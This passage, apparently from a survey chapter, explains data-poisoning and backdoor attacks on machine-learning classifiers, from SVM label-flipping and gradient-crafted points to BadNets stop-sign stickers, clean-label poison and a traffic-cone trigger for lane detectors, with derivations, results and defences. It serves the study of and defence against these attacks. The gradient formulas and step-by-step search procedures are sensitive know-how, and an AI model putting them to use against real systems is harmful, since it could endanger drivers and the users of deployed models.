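| Straight line, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight line, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved line, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved line, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Random label flips do little damage because they push the decision boundary in different directions. Flips near the boundary also do little, since a soft-margin SVM tolerates violations there. A developer who tests an SVM only against random labelling errors will therefore underestimate the damage a hostile annotator could do.

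Across ten real datasets, with an RBF kernel and 200 training examples, ALFA had to flip between 2.2 and 22.3 per cent of the labels to raise the SVM's error to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Random flipping needed between 6.6 and 41.8 per cent. The lowest figures come from a dataset on which the clean SVM already had an error of at least 35 per cent, so its error had less far to rise.

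ALFA's advantage was much smaller with the linear kernel. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other methods with both kernels, but in their results for 200 examples, furthest-first did better on four of the ten datasets and equally well on a fifth. This matters for practical risk because furthest-first needs no optimisation, so an annotator could imitate it by mislabelling the clearest examples, although those mistakes would also be the easiest for a reviewer to see.

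An attacker needs to flip more labels as the training set grows. On "acoustic", a dataset of vehicle sounds, ALFA brought a linear SVM to 50 per cent error by flipping about 17 per cent of the labels, whether there were 100, 200 or 300 examples. The number of flips therefore rose from 17 to 52. With the RBF kernel, the share also rose, from 2.9 to 7.8 per cent, or from about 3 labels to 23.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014) brought the two lines of work together in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. They revised ALFA and the 2011 attack and added two more. One treats labels as continuous numbers, follows the gradient of the SVM's loss and converts the largest changes into flips. The other builds groups of flips that do more damage together than separately. On artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from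 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. On five real datasets, all four attacks brought the error close to 50 per cent by flipping a fifth of the labels, while the simple methods hardly reached 30 per cent. The group-building attack was generally the most harmful, but it took far more computing time.

Earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF because they limit how much a change to one example's features can affect the SVM. This limit helps little when the attacker changes only the label. In their experiments, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that a curved boundary can even be more vulnerable than a linear one, because well-placed label flips can bend it.

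All four attacks assume that the attacker knows the full training set and the learning method, and that every label is equally easy to change. The later paper *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* attributes the weakness to the SVM's reliance on a subset of its training points and changes the training problem to reduce the risk.

### Designing a new training point

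In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov instead let the attacker add a new training example and shape it freely. This is realistic where a defender collects training data from outside. Security companies do this when they gather malware from public repositories or from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks.

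The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper its Test of Time Award in 2022, ten years after it was presented there. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the awards committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning. The University of Liechtenstein reported that it ranked first among the 244 papers presented at the 2012 conference.

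The attacker chooses a label *y*<sub>c</sub> for the new point and keeps it fixed. The task is to find the position *x*<sub>c</sub> that does the most harm. To measure harm, the attacker sets aside a validation set from the same source as the training data and computes the hinge loss on it:

$$L(x_c)=\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\,1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained with the crafted point included. The loss has several peaks across the point's possible positions, and no formula gives the highest one directly. The three researchers therefore use gradient ascent. They calculate which small movement of the point raises the loss fastest, move it that way and repeat. This is difficult because each movement changes the trained SVM, and the attacker needs to know how it changes.

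### How the SVM responds when the point moves

The answer comes from conditions that any fully trained SVM must satisfy. For each training point *i*, define

$$g_i=\sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j+y_i b-1$$

This equals *y*<sub>i</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − 1, so its sign indicates which side of the margin's edge the point is on. It must be positive for reserve points, zero for margin points and negative for error points. The weights must also balance between the two classes, so that the sum of *y*<sub>j</sub>α<sub>j</sub> is zero.

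Suppose that the crafted point is an error point and moves a very short distance, so that no training point changes group. Reserve weights then stay at 0 and error weights stay at *C*. Only *b* and the weights of the margin points can change, and they must change in a way that keeps every margin point exactly on the edge. Writing *s* for the margin points and *c* for the crafted point, and differentiating both conditions, gives

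$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c}+y_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}+\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}=0,\qquad y_s^{\top}\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c}=0$$

The last term of the first equation is the disturbance that the moving point causes at the margin. The two terms before it are the SVM's adjustments, which must cancel the disturbance. There are as many equations as unknowns, and the solution is

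$$\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c}=-\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\big(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1}-vv^{\top}\big)\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c},\qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}=-\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\,v^{\top}\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}$$

Here $v = Q_{ss}^{-1}y_s$ and $\zeta = y_s^{\top}v$. The attacker can therefore predict, without retraining, how a small movement of the crafted point will change the trained SVM.

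In the earlier example on a line, with *C* = 1, moving the false point from 0.8 to 0.9 should raise the weights of the margin points at −1 and 2 by 0.033 each and leave *b* unchanged. Retraining confirms this. The boundary stays at 0.5 because two margin points on a line are enough to fix both *w* and *b*. In images with hundreds of pixels, the margin points constrain the boundary much less, so it can turn.

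The last step is to add up the effects on the validation set. Moving the crafted point changes the loss on validation point *k* directly, through the kernel value between the two points, and indirectly, through the adjusted weights and *b*. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c}=-\alpha_c\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\Big(M_k\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c}\Big),\qquad M_k=-\frac1\zeta\Big(Q_{ks}\big(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1}-vv^{\top}\big)+y_k v^{\top}\Big)$$

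The sum covers only validation points with a loss above zero, since a tiny movement does not affect the others. The published formula omits the leading minus sign that the definition of *L* requires.

The crafted point's position enters the gradient only through the kernel, so the attacker can switch kernels by substituting a different derivative:

| Kernel | $K(x_i,x_c)$ | Derivative with respect to $x_c$ |
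|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_i\cdot x_c$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial | $(x_i\cdot x_c+R)^d$ | $d\,(x_i\cdot x_c+R)^{d-1}\,x_i$ |
| RBF | $e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x_i-x_c\rVert^2}$ | $\gamma\,K(x_i,x_c)\,(x_i-x_c)$ |

Earlier attacks on non-linear SVMs could construct a harmful point only in the kernel's feature space, and the attacker had no practical way to find a real input that corresponded to it. This attack takes the derivative with respect to the input itself, which for an image gives how much to brighten or darken each pixel.

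### The search, and why it needs a boundary

The complete search runs as follows:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
3. Update the SVM to include this point, compute the gradient, and move the point a small fixed distance in that direction.
4. Repeat the third step until the validation loss stops rising noticeably.

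The distance has to be small because the formulas hold only while every training point stays in its group. Many optimisation programs try several step lengths and keep the best, but here each long step would require a lot of computation to update the SVM. The starting point also matters because if the crafted point becomes a reserve point, its weight α<sub>c</sub> drops to zero, the whole gradient vanishes and the search stops.

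With a linear kernel, the attacker must also confine the point to a limited region. The product of two points grows with their distance from the origin, so a point far from all the others can have a very large influence. In the example on a line, a false negative at 2 or at 8 leaves the boundary at 0.5. At 9 or beyond, *w* falls to zero and the SVM classifies every input as negative. The gradient is zero at 0.8, so a search by small steps can miss this much more harmful position. A defender who rejects values outside the normal range would block such distant points. The RBF kernel reduces the problem, because a point's influence fades as it moves away from the data.

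### Results on two clouds of points and on handwritten digits

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov first tested the attack on artificial data in two dimensions. Each class was a round cloud of points, one centred 1.5 units to the left of the origin and the other 1.5 units to the right, with 25 training points per class and 500 for validation. One crafted point made up about 2 per cent of the poisoned training set. To check the search by brute force, which is feasible in two dimensions, they also trained a separate SVM for each possible position of the crafted point and mapped the resulting loss.

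With the linear kernel, the search ended at a corner of the permitted square, while with the RBF kernel it found a peak inside the square that happened to have the highest classification error on the map. The maps showed that hinge loss and classification error rise in roughly the same places. Classification error changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so this overlap supports using hinge loss as the attacker's goal instead.

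They then used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear SVMs with *C* = 1 to separate three pairs of digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0). Each SVM had 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs they show, the clean SVMs misclassified 2 to 5 per cent of images. Adding one crafted image to the training set raised the error to between 15 and 20 per cent.

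The search starts from an ordinary image with the wrong label, so the first step of each run also shows the effect of a single labelling mistake. The optimised image did considerably more damage. A 7 labelled "1" lost some of its slant at the bottom and came to resemble a 1, the lower part of a 9 became rounder like that of an 8, and a ring of noise somewhat like a 0 appeared around a 4. The search therefore made the images look slightly more like the digits they were falsely labelled as, although its goal did not reward this.

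The three researchers describe these runs as examples, so the rise to 15–20 per cent may not be typical. They also added more crafted points one at a time and averaged the results over many random draws of training and validation images. The average error grew steadily with the share of crafted points, but the error varied widely between draws, which they attribute to the small training and validation sets.

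### What the attacker must know and control

The result depends heavily on the size of the training set. One image among 101 is about 1 per cent of the data. The same image would have much less influence among 100,000 others if *C* stayed the same, because *C* caps the image's weight and pixel values have a fixed range. The digit experiments also used only two classes at a time and a linear kernel.

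The attacker also has to know the whole training set. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov concede that this is generally unrealistic, but reply in part that a defender should know the worst case. Their search may not find the worst case, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and choosing points one at a time can miss a more damaging combination. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with full knowledge could do.

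Biggio and colleagues also reply that an attacker could collect a surrogate dataset from the same source and use it to prepare the poison, for example by recording network traffic to imitate the training data of an intrusion detector. The argument is plausible, but they left testing it for poisoning to future work. They did test surrogates for evasion, using 100 PDF files to imitate a detector trained on 500, and evaded the real detector almost as often as with full knowledge. Poisoning may transfer less well, because the best position for a crafted point depends on which training examples lie on the margin, and those examples differ between samples.

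The attack also assumes that the attacker controls the label. If a trusted person labels each new example, the attacker has to make an image that this person will label as the attack requires. The three researchers call this an important practical limitation and leave it unsolved. In a set of 100 digits, a reviewer would probably notice a smeared 7 marked "1". Such an image is harder to spot in a large dataset full of poor handwriting, but it also does less harm there.

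Finally, the attacker has to turn the calculated features into a real object. This is trivial with digits, because the pixels are the features. Biggio and colleagues also tested malware in PDF files, where a detector counts how often certain keywords occur. Adding keywords is easy, since the format allows new objects in a later version of the file, but removing them can break the file. The researchers report that SVMs with linear and non-linear kernels were vulnerable to both evasion and poisoning in tests on digits and PDF files.

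## Traffic signs and hidden triggers in neural networks

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov could calculate how an SVM changes when a training point moves because a fully trained SVM satisfies a set of exact conditions. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* why an attacker cannot use the same shortcut on deep networks. An SVM's training problem is convex, so any point where the loss stops falling is its lowest point. A deep network's loss has many local minima, and developers usually stop training before the network reaches one. The formula for the model's response then fails because it assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero.

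The calculation would also be far too large, because the attacker would have to invert the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues used a small digit-recognition network with more than 450,000 parameters, and its Hessian would have over 200 billion entries.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a small change to one training example would move a model's parameters. Statisticians developed the method for small linear models, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. Suppose the attacker adds a small change δ to a training image *x* with label *y*, hoping to raise the loss ℓ<sub>t</sub> on a target image. With *n* training examples and Hessian *H*, the estimated effect is

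$$\Delta\ell_t\approx-\frac1n\,\big(\nabla_\theta\ell_t\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y)\big]\,\delta$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term in brackets, multiplied by δ, is the change in the image's pull on the parameters during training. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this change into a movement of the parameters, which is small in directions where the other training examples strongly constrain them. Multiplying by the gradient on the left gives the resulting change in the target's loss.

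Koh and Liang find $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell_t$ by repeatedly multiplying *H* by vectors, without computing *H* itself. Each product takes about as much work as computing an ordinary gradient.

Koh and Liang tested the attack on Inception v3, a large image classifier, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish with 1,800 training images. Before the attack, the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They targeted each of the 591 separately, altering one training image in up to 100 small steps and retraining the model after each step. For 335 of these images (57 per cent), altering a single training image, or 0.06 per cent of the training set, was enough to flip the model's answer. Altering two training images was enough for 77 per cent of the targets, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

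The changes were so small that each altered image rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. A reviewer could not see them, but saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them, so the attacker would need to deliver pixel values of higher precision. In the network's features, the altered image moved about as far from the original as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class. Koh and Liang therefore thought a defender might find the poison by examining features instead of pixels.

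In another test, a single altered training image flipped the model's predictions for 16 of 30 target photographs of one dog. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. Ambiguous and mislabelled images work well for this attack because their high loss gives them more influence on the model's parameters.

Koh and Liang froze every layer of the network except the last. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, so the attack worked in conditions much like those of an SVM. They also checked their estimates on a network in which every layer was trained. The estimates correlated well with the results of actual retraining (0.86), but this network had only 2,616 parameters.

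Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates get worse as networks grow. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and measured the ranking's correlation with one from retraining, where 1 means perfect agreement. For a tiny network that classified flowers from a few measurements, the correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large parameters and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and for deeper networks the estimates were often wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even retraining gave noisy results, so there was no reliable value to compare the estimates with. Basu and colleagues attributed the errors partly to the sharper curvature of the loss in deep networks, but Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting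 the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause still unclear.

### Following the training run backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the assumption that training has finished. Their method, back-gradient optimisation, treats the trained model as the result of a fixed number of small steps and adds up the poison's effect on each one.

Suppose the lane model, which predicts the average of 100 labels, moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards that average in each training step. Raising one label by 1 metre raises the average by 1 centimetre, so the first step raises the prediction by 1 millimetre. Each later step shrinks the existing effect by a tenth and adds another millimetre. After 20 steps the total is 8.8 millimetres, close to the 10 millimetres that complete training would give. An attacker can therefore get a useful gradient from a short training run.

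In a network, the calculation runs from the last training step to the first, starting with the effect of the final parameters on the attacker's goal. At each step, it adds the effect of the poisoned point on that update and works out how the parameters before the update affected the goal. Storing the parameters from every step would take a lot of memory, so the program reconstructs them by undoing the updates one at a time. This requires the training steps to be smooth and reversible.

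The method worked well on simple models. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15 per cent of the data could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30 per cent, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25 per cent. Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried to make a linear classifier misread handwritten 8s as 3s. Adding at most 40 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent, with little effect on the other digits.

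The digit-recognition network with 450,000 parameters was much harder to poison. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 did not significantly raise its error. Ten images prepared for a linear classifier raised that classifier's error from 2 to 4.3 per cent but had no effect on the network. Muñoz-González and colleagues described the experiment as a proof of concept, covering only three digits and less than 1 per cent poisoned data, and did not claim that deep networks resist poisoning in general.

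### BadNets: a second rule in the same network

The flexibility that protects a deep network's overall accuracy from a few false examples also lets an attacker give it a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University demonstrated such backdoors in *BadNets* (2017).

The attacker in Gu and colleagues' study is either a company hired to train a network or someone who publishes a pretrained network for others to download. The customer specifies the network's architecture and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. Unlike someone who only supplies data, this attacker can also change the training settings or edit the parameters directly, but Gu and colleagues created their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set.

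Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, adding copies of training images with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91 per cent of the time. Its error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned network. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, and the attack succeeded over 99 per cent of the time. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10 per cent of the training set. For some of the attacks, they had to adjust the training settings, which a data supplier could not do.

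For traffic signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and classifies each one. They trained it on a public dataset of 8,612 American road images, with signs grouped into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They digitally pasted it into copies of the training images, using the annotation boxes to position and scale it, but could not match the angle of the sign. In these copies, they changed the label of the stop signs to "speed limit".

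| Trigger in the training data | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, stop signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 89.7% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues give no poisoning rate for the sign experiments, so the table does not show how little poison would have been enough. The table also omits the stickers' effect on an unpoisoned network, but they tested this in a second attack, where any wrong answer to a sign with the yellow square counted as a success. The sticker lowered the unpoisoned network's accuracy from 90 to 82 per cent and the backdoored network's to 1.3 per cent. The sticker alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the attack's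 success.

They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a trigger pasted in by computer can carry over to a real object, but the test used only one photograph, so it did not cover other lighting or camera positions. Researchers later tested physical triggers on roads more thoroughly.

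### What survived retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor carries over when a developer adapts a downloaded network to a new task. They retrained their backdoored network for American signs on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. They kept the feature layers and trained the last three layers from scratch.

On clean Swedish signs, the resulting network was 74.9 per cent accurate, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent of a network built from an unpoisoned American one. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, while the comparison network still reached 70.2 per cent. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Some neurons in the last retained layer still responded only to the sticker, and their output disrupted the new layers. But the attacker could no longer rely on causing a particular wrong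 answer, because the customer had retrained the layers that classify the signs.

An attacker can strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights that feed these neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy on signs with the sticker dropped to 45.1 per cent, and accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 per cent. The 25 per cent drop that Gu and colleagues give in their abstract depends on this step. Changing the weights requires access to the network itself, so an attacker who can only poison the data could not do it.

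Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained pretrained networks. Their example was the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository with 39 models. Many of its pages listed a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file, but 22 pages had none. For another model, the checksum did not match the file, probably because the model's author had forgotten to update the checksum. None of the 24 comments on that model's page mentioned the mismatch.

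### Why test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Suppose a share *q* of the test images contains the trigger. The measured accuracy is then

$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}}+q\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

In an ordinary test set, *q* is zero. Even if one image in 1,000 contained the trigger, a backdoor that always worked could lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Adding more ordinary test images gives a more precise measurement of $A_{\text{clean}}$, which the attacker has deliberately kept high.

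A tester who suspects a backdoor could paste likely triggers onto test images, but there are too many possibilities to try. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, a three-by-three black-and-white pattern can have 512 designs and 676 positions, or about 346,000 combinations. Later defences therefore search the network itself for signs of a trigger.

Ordinary testing can still reveal a backdoor's side effects. The bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs by 12 percentage points, although average accuracy over all signs fell by only 2.9 points. A customer might have noticed this by comparing the accuracy for each class with that of an honestly trained network, but customers who outsource training often have no such network.

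### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who only supplies data cannot hide false labels as a trainer can, and so has more use for clean-label poison. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced feature collision, which gives a correctly labelled image nearly the same features as the target. If the target $x_t$ is an aeroplane and the attacker starts from a picture of a frog, $x_b$, the poisoned image is the solution of

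$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the poison close to the frog in pixel space, and β sets the weight of this term relative to closeness to the aeroplane in feature space.

A clean network would classify this frog as an aeroplane. Training on the label "frog" corrects this by moving the boundary between the classes, which can also put the target aeroplane on the frog side. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a version with several poisoned frogs, which surround the aeroplane in feature space so that the new boundary encloses it.

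Feature collision works less well when the attacker does not know the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes how an attacker can instead prepare the poison on several surrogate networks at once. The attacker has to rescale the feature distances first, or the network with the largest feature values would dominate the search.

Gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew* (2020), does not need the poison and the target to look alike to the network. It relies on the direction in which each image would push the parameters during training. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's false label, and $g_p$ the gradient of the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels. A training step of size η on the poisoned images changes the target's loss by about $-\eta\,g_t\cdot g_p$. The attacker therefore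 makes faint changes to the poisoned images to maximise

$$\cos(g_t,g_p)=\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

If the cosine is close to 1, training on the correctly labelled poison moves the parameters in almost the same direction as training on the target with the false label. The attacker computes both gradients on an already trained surrogate and does not need to retrain it for every candidate poison. The gradients cover the parameters of all layers, which makes the method suitable for networks trained from scratch. Cinà and colleagues report that it succeeds on such networks even with large datasets. The method still depends on the two gradients pointing in similar directions in the victim's network, whose parameters differ from the surrogate's and change throughout training.

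### Results under other conditions

Researchers had tested these attacks on different networks and datasets, which made their success rates hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced a common benchmark for backdoors and targeted attacks. They showed that an attack's success can vary substantially with the training procedure, architecture and dataset, according to Khan and Abusaqer's summary in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026). Such variation would be expected of the clean-label attacks, since feature collision depends on a particular set of features and gradient matching on particular gradients. A high success rate on one research network is therefore weak evidence about a carmaker's network with a different architecture and training procedure.

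An attack that uses a visible trigger and false labels depends much less on such details. Khan and Abusaqer compared this attack with random label flipping on three older classifiers: logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They poisoned 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images (400, 800 or 1,600). The trigger was a white square of three by three pixels in the bottom right corner, and the attack succeeded if the model assigned an image with the square to class 0. The table gives the results for 20 per cent poison.

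| Dataset and model | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, flipped labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
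| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

A poisoning rate of 5 per cent was enough for the backdoor to work on at least 96.67 per cent of triggered images, while accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. The random forest had the highest accuracy on clean data and was barely affected by flipped labels, but it was just as easy to backdoor as the other models. A model's resistance to labelling errors is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to backdoors.

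Even a simple model such as logistic regression can learn a backdoor. It gives each pixel a weight for each class and adds up the weighted pixel values. In clean digits the corner pixels are dark, so their weights have almost no effect. Training on poisoned data can therefore raise the weights that link these pixels to class 0 without changing how the model classifies clean digits.

Khan and Abusaqer did not test neural networks or traffic signs, and even their lowest poisoning rate meant 400 poisoned images. They also chose the flipped labels at random, which does less damage than ALFA's carefully chosen flips. Each result comes from a single random selection of images, which may explain why the SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20 per cent of labels flipped than with 10 per cent.

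### Faint patterns across a whole dataset of signs

Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, returned to traffic signs with a clean-label availability attack. They added faint patterns to the training images that make the signs easier to classify. Most poisoning attacks look for changes that raise the model's loss on clean images, but here the attacker minimises the training loss:

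$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(X+\delta;\theta),Y\big)$$

The program alternates between adjusting the patterns δ and training the network's parameters θ, both to lower the loss on the images *X* with their correct labels *Y*. The limit ε keeps the patterns faint. Every image of the same kind of sign receives the same pattern, so a network can reach a very low loss by recognising the pattern, and it learns little about the sign. Real signs do not have these patterns, so the network fails on them.

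Hapuarachchi and colleagues poisoned all 31,367 training images of a German dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign by adding patterns to them. Patterns that could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255 reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on clean test images from 99.90 to 10.6 per cent. A careful observer can just see these patterns. Patterns limited to 4 steps are barely visible, and they reduced accuracy to 52.10 per cent. On a smaller Chinese dataset with 58 kinds of sign, the 16-step patterns reduced accuracy from 98.56 to 25.18 per cent.

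An attacker must control almost the entire dataset for the attack to work. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues left 5 per cent of the German images (about 1,570) clean, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. A carmaker that adds even a modest number of its own recordings would therefore avoid most of the damage, but one that trains only on a downloaded dataset might not.

As a defence, they applied nonlinear transformations to the training images. Converting an image to greyscale replaces the three colour values at each pixel with one, which removes much of a pattern that differs between colours. The other transformations randomly changed brightness and hue or inverted the pixel values. Their program applies one transformation to the poisoned data, trains a network and tests it on clean images. If accuracy is still too low, it adds a second set of transformed images and trains again. Greyscale alone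 restored accuracy to over 99 per cent against the weaker patterns on the German dataset. Against the strongest patterns, all three transformations together raised accuracy from 10.6 to 96.05 per cent.

The defence needs clean images to decide when to stop. A developer who has enough of them could instead add them to the training set, and Hapuarachchi and colleagues' results suggest this would be about as effective. They also measured the final accuracy on the same clean images they used to decide when to stop, so it may be slightly too high.

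They also built a detector, a small neural network that classifies each image as clean or poisoned. They trained and tested it on German sign images, half of which they had poisoned. It was right 99.97 per cent of the time for the strongest patterns and 99.11 per cent for the faintest. But they had trained it on labelled examples of the same attack they used to test it, which a defender would not normally have. It might also miss other kinds of poison.

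A detector with about 99 per cent accuracy is good enough for this attack, which poisons nearly every image, but not for finding rare poison. If a driving dataset contained 100 poisoned images among a million, and the detector made mistakes equally often on clean and poisoned images, it would find about 99 of the 100 but also flag about 8,900 clean images. Because the poisoned images look clean to the eye, reviewers would need another way to tell them apart from the rest.

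## Lane detection misled by two traffic cones

A lane detector outputs lines, whereas a sign classifier outputs a label. Each line is a list of points in the camera image that follows one lane boundary. Driving software steers by these lines, so an attacker who can alter them may be able to turn the vehicle. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a pair of traffic cones to trigger what they describe as the first backdoor in a lane detector.

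Some lane detectors decide whether each pixel belongs to a lane boundary, and others pick the line's most likely position in each row of pixels. A third kind adjusts a set of candidate lines, called anchors, and a fourth computes the coefficients of a curve. Han and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on all four kinds, so they altered the annotated lines that every detector learns from.

### A dishonest annotation company

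The attacker in the threat model is a company that supplies or annotates driving data. It can put a small share of poisoned images into the training set, but it does not control the training or know which kind of detector the customer will use.

The two cones stand close together in the neighbouring lane, near the boundary, one upright and one lying on its side. Cones are common on roads, so neither a developer nor a passenger would find them suspicious. But this arrangement is rare, and Han and colleagues did not find it in the common driving datasets they inspected. An attacker needs a rare trigger because ordinary roadworks would otherwise activate the backdoor and expose it.

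The first version of the attack is dirty-label poisoning. The attacker pastes the cones into an image at the right size for the camera, then changes the annotation of the nearby lane boundary so that it veers into the next lane, leaving the other annotations correct. A detector trained on such images learns to predict the veering boundary when the cones are present and the correct one otherwise.

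A company that only labels lane lines would have to return altered images with its annotations to carry out this attack. A customer who kept the original files could find every altered image by comparing the two sets, so the attack better suits a vendor that also collects the recordings.

### Twenty poisoned images

Han and colleagues used TuSimple, a public dataset of highway scenes with 3,626 training images. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of these images and trained four detectors, one of each kind. They tested each detector on 50 clean images and on the same images with the cones added.

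They measured the effect as a rotation angle, the angle between the direction in which the vehicle should go and the direction that the predicted lines imply:

$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

Here $P_s$ is the vehicle's position, $P_g$ is the point midway between the far ends of the two annotated boundaries of its lane, and $P_t$ is the corresponding point for the predicted boundaries. If the lane runs straight up the image and ends 300 pixels above the vehicle's position, an angle of 20 degrees moves its far end about 109 pixels to one side. The table gives the average angles in degrees.

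| Detector | Unpoisoned model, cones | 20 poisoned images, no cones | 20 poisoned images, cones | 100 poisoned images, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (pixels) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| UltraFast (rows) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| LaneATT (anchors) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| PolyLaneNet (curves) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

Twenty poisoned images, 0.55 per cent of the training set, were enough to turn the predicted direction by 16 to 25 degrees. The cones had almost no effect on unpoisoned detectors, so the poison caused the turn. Five times as many poisoned images added at most 5 degrees, which suggests fewer than 20 might also work, though Han and colleagues did not test this.

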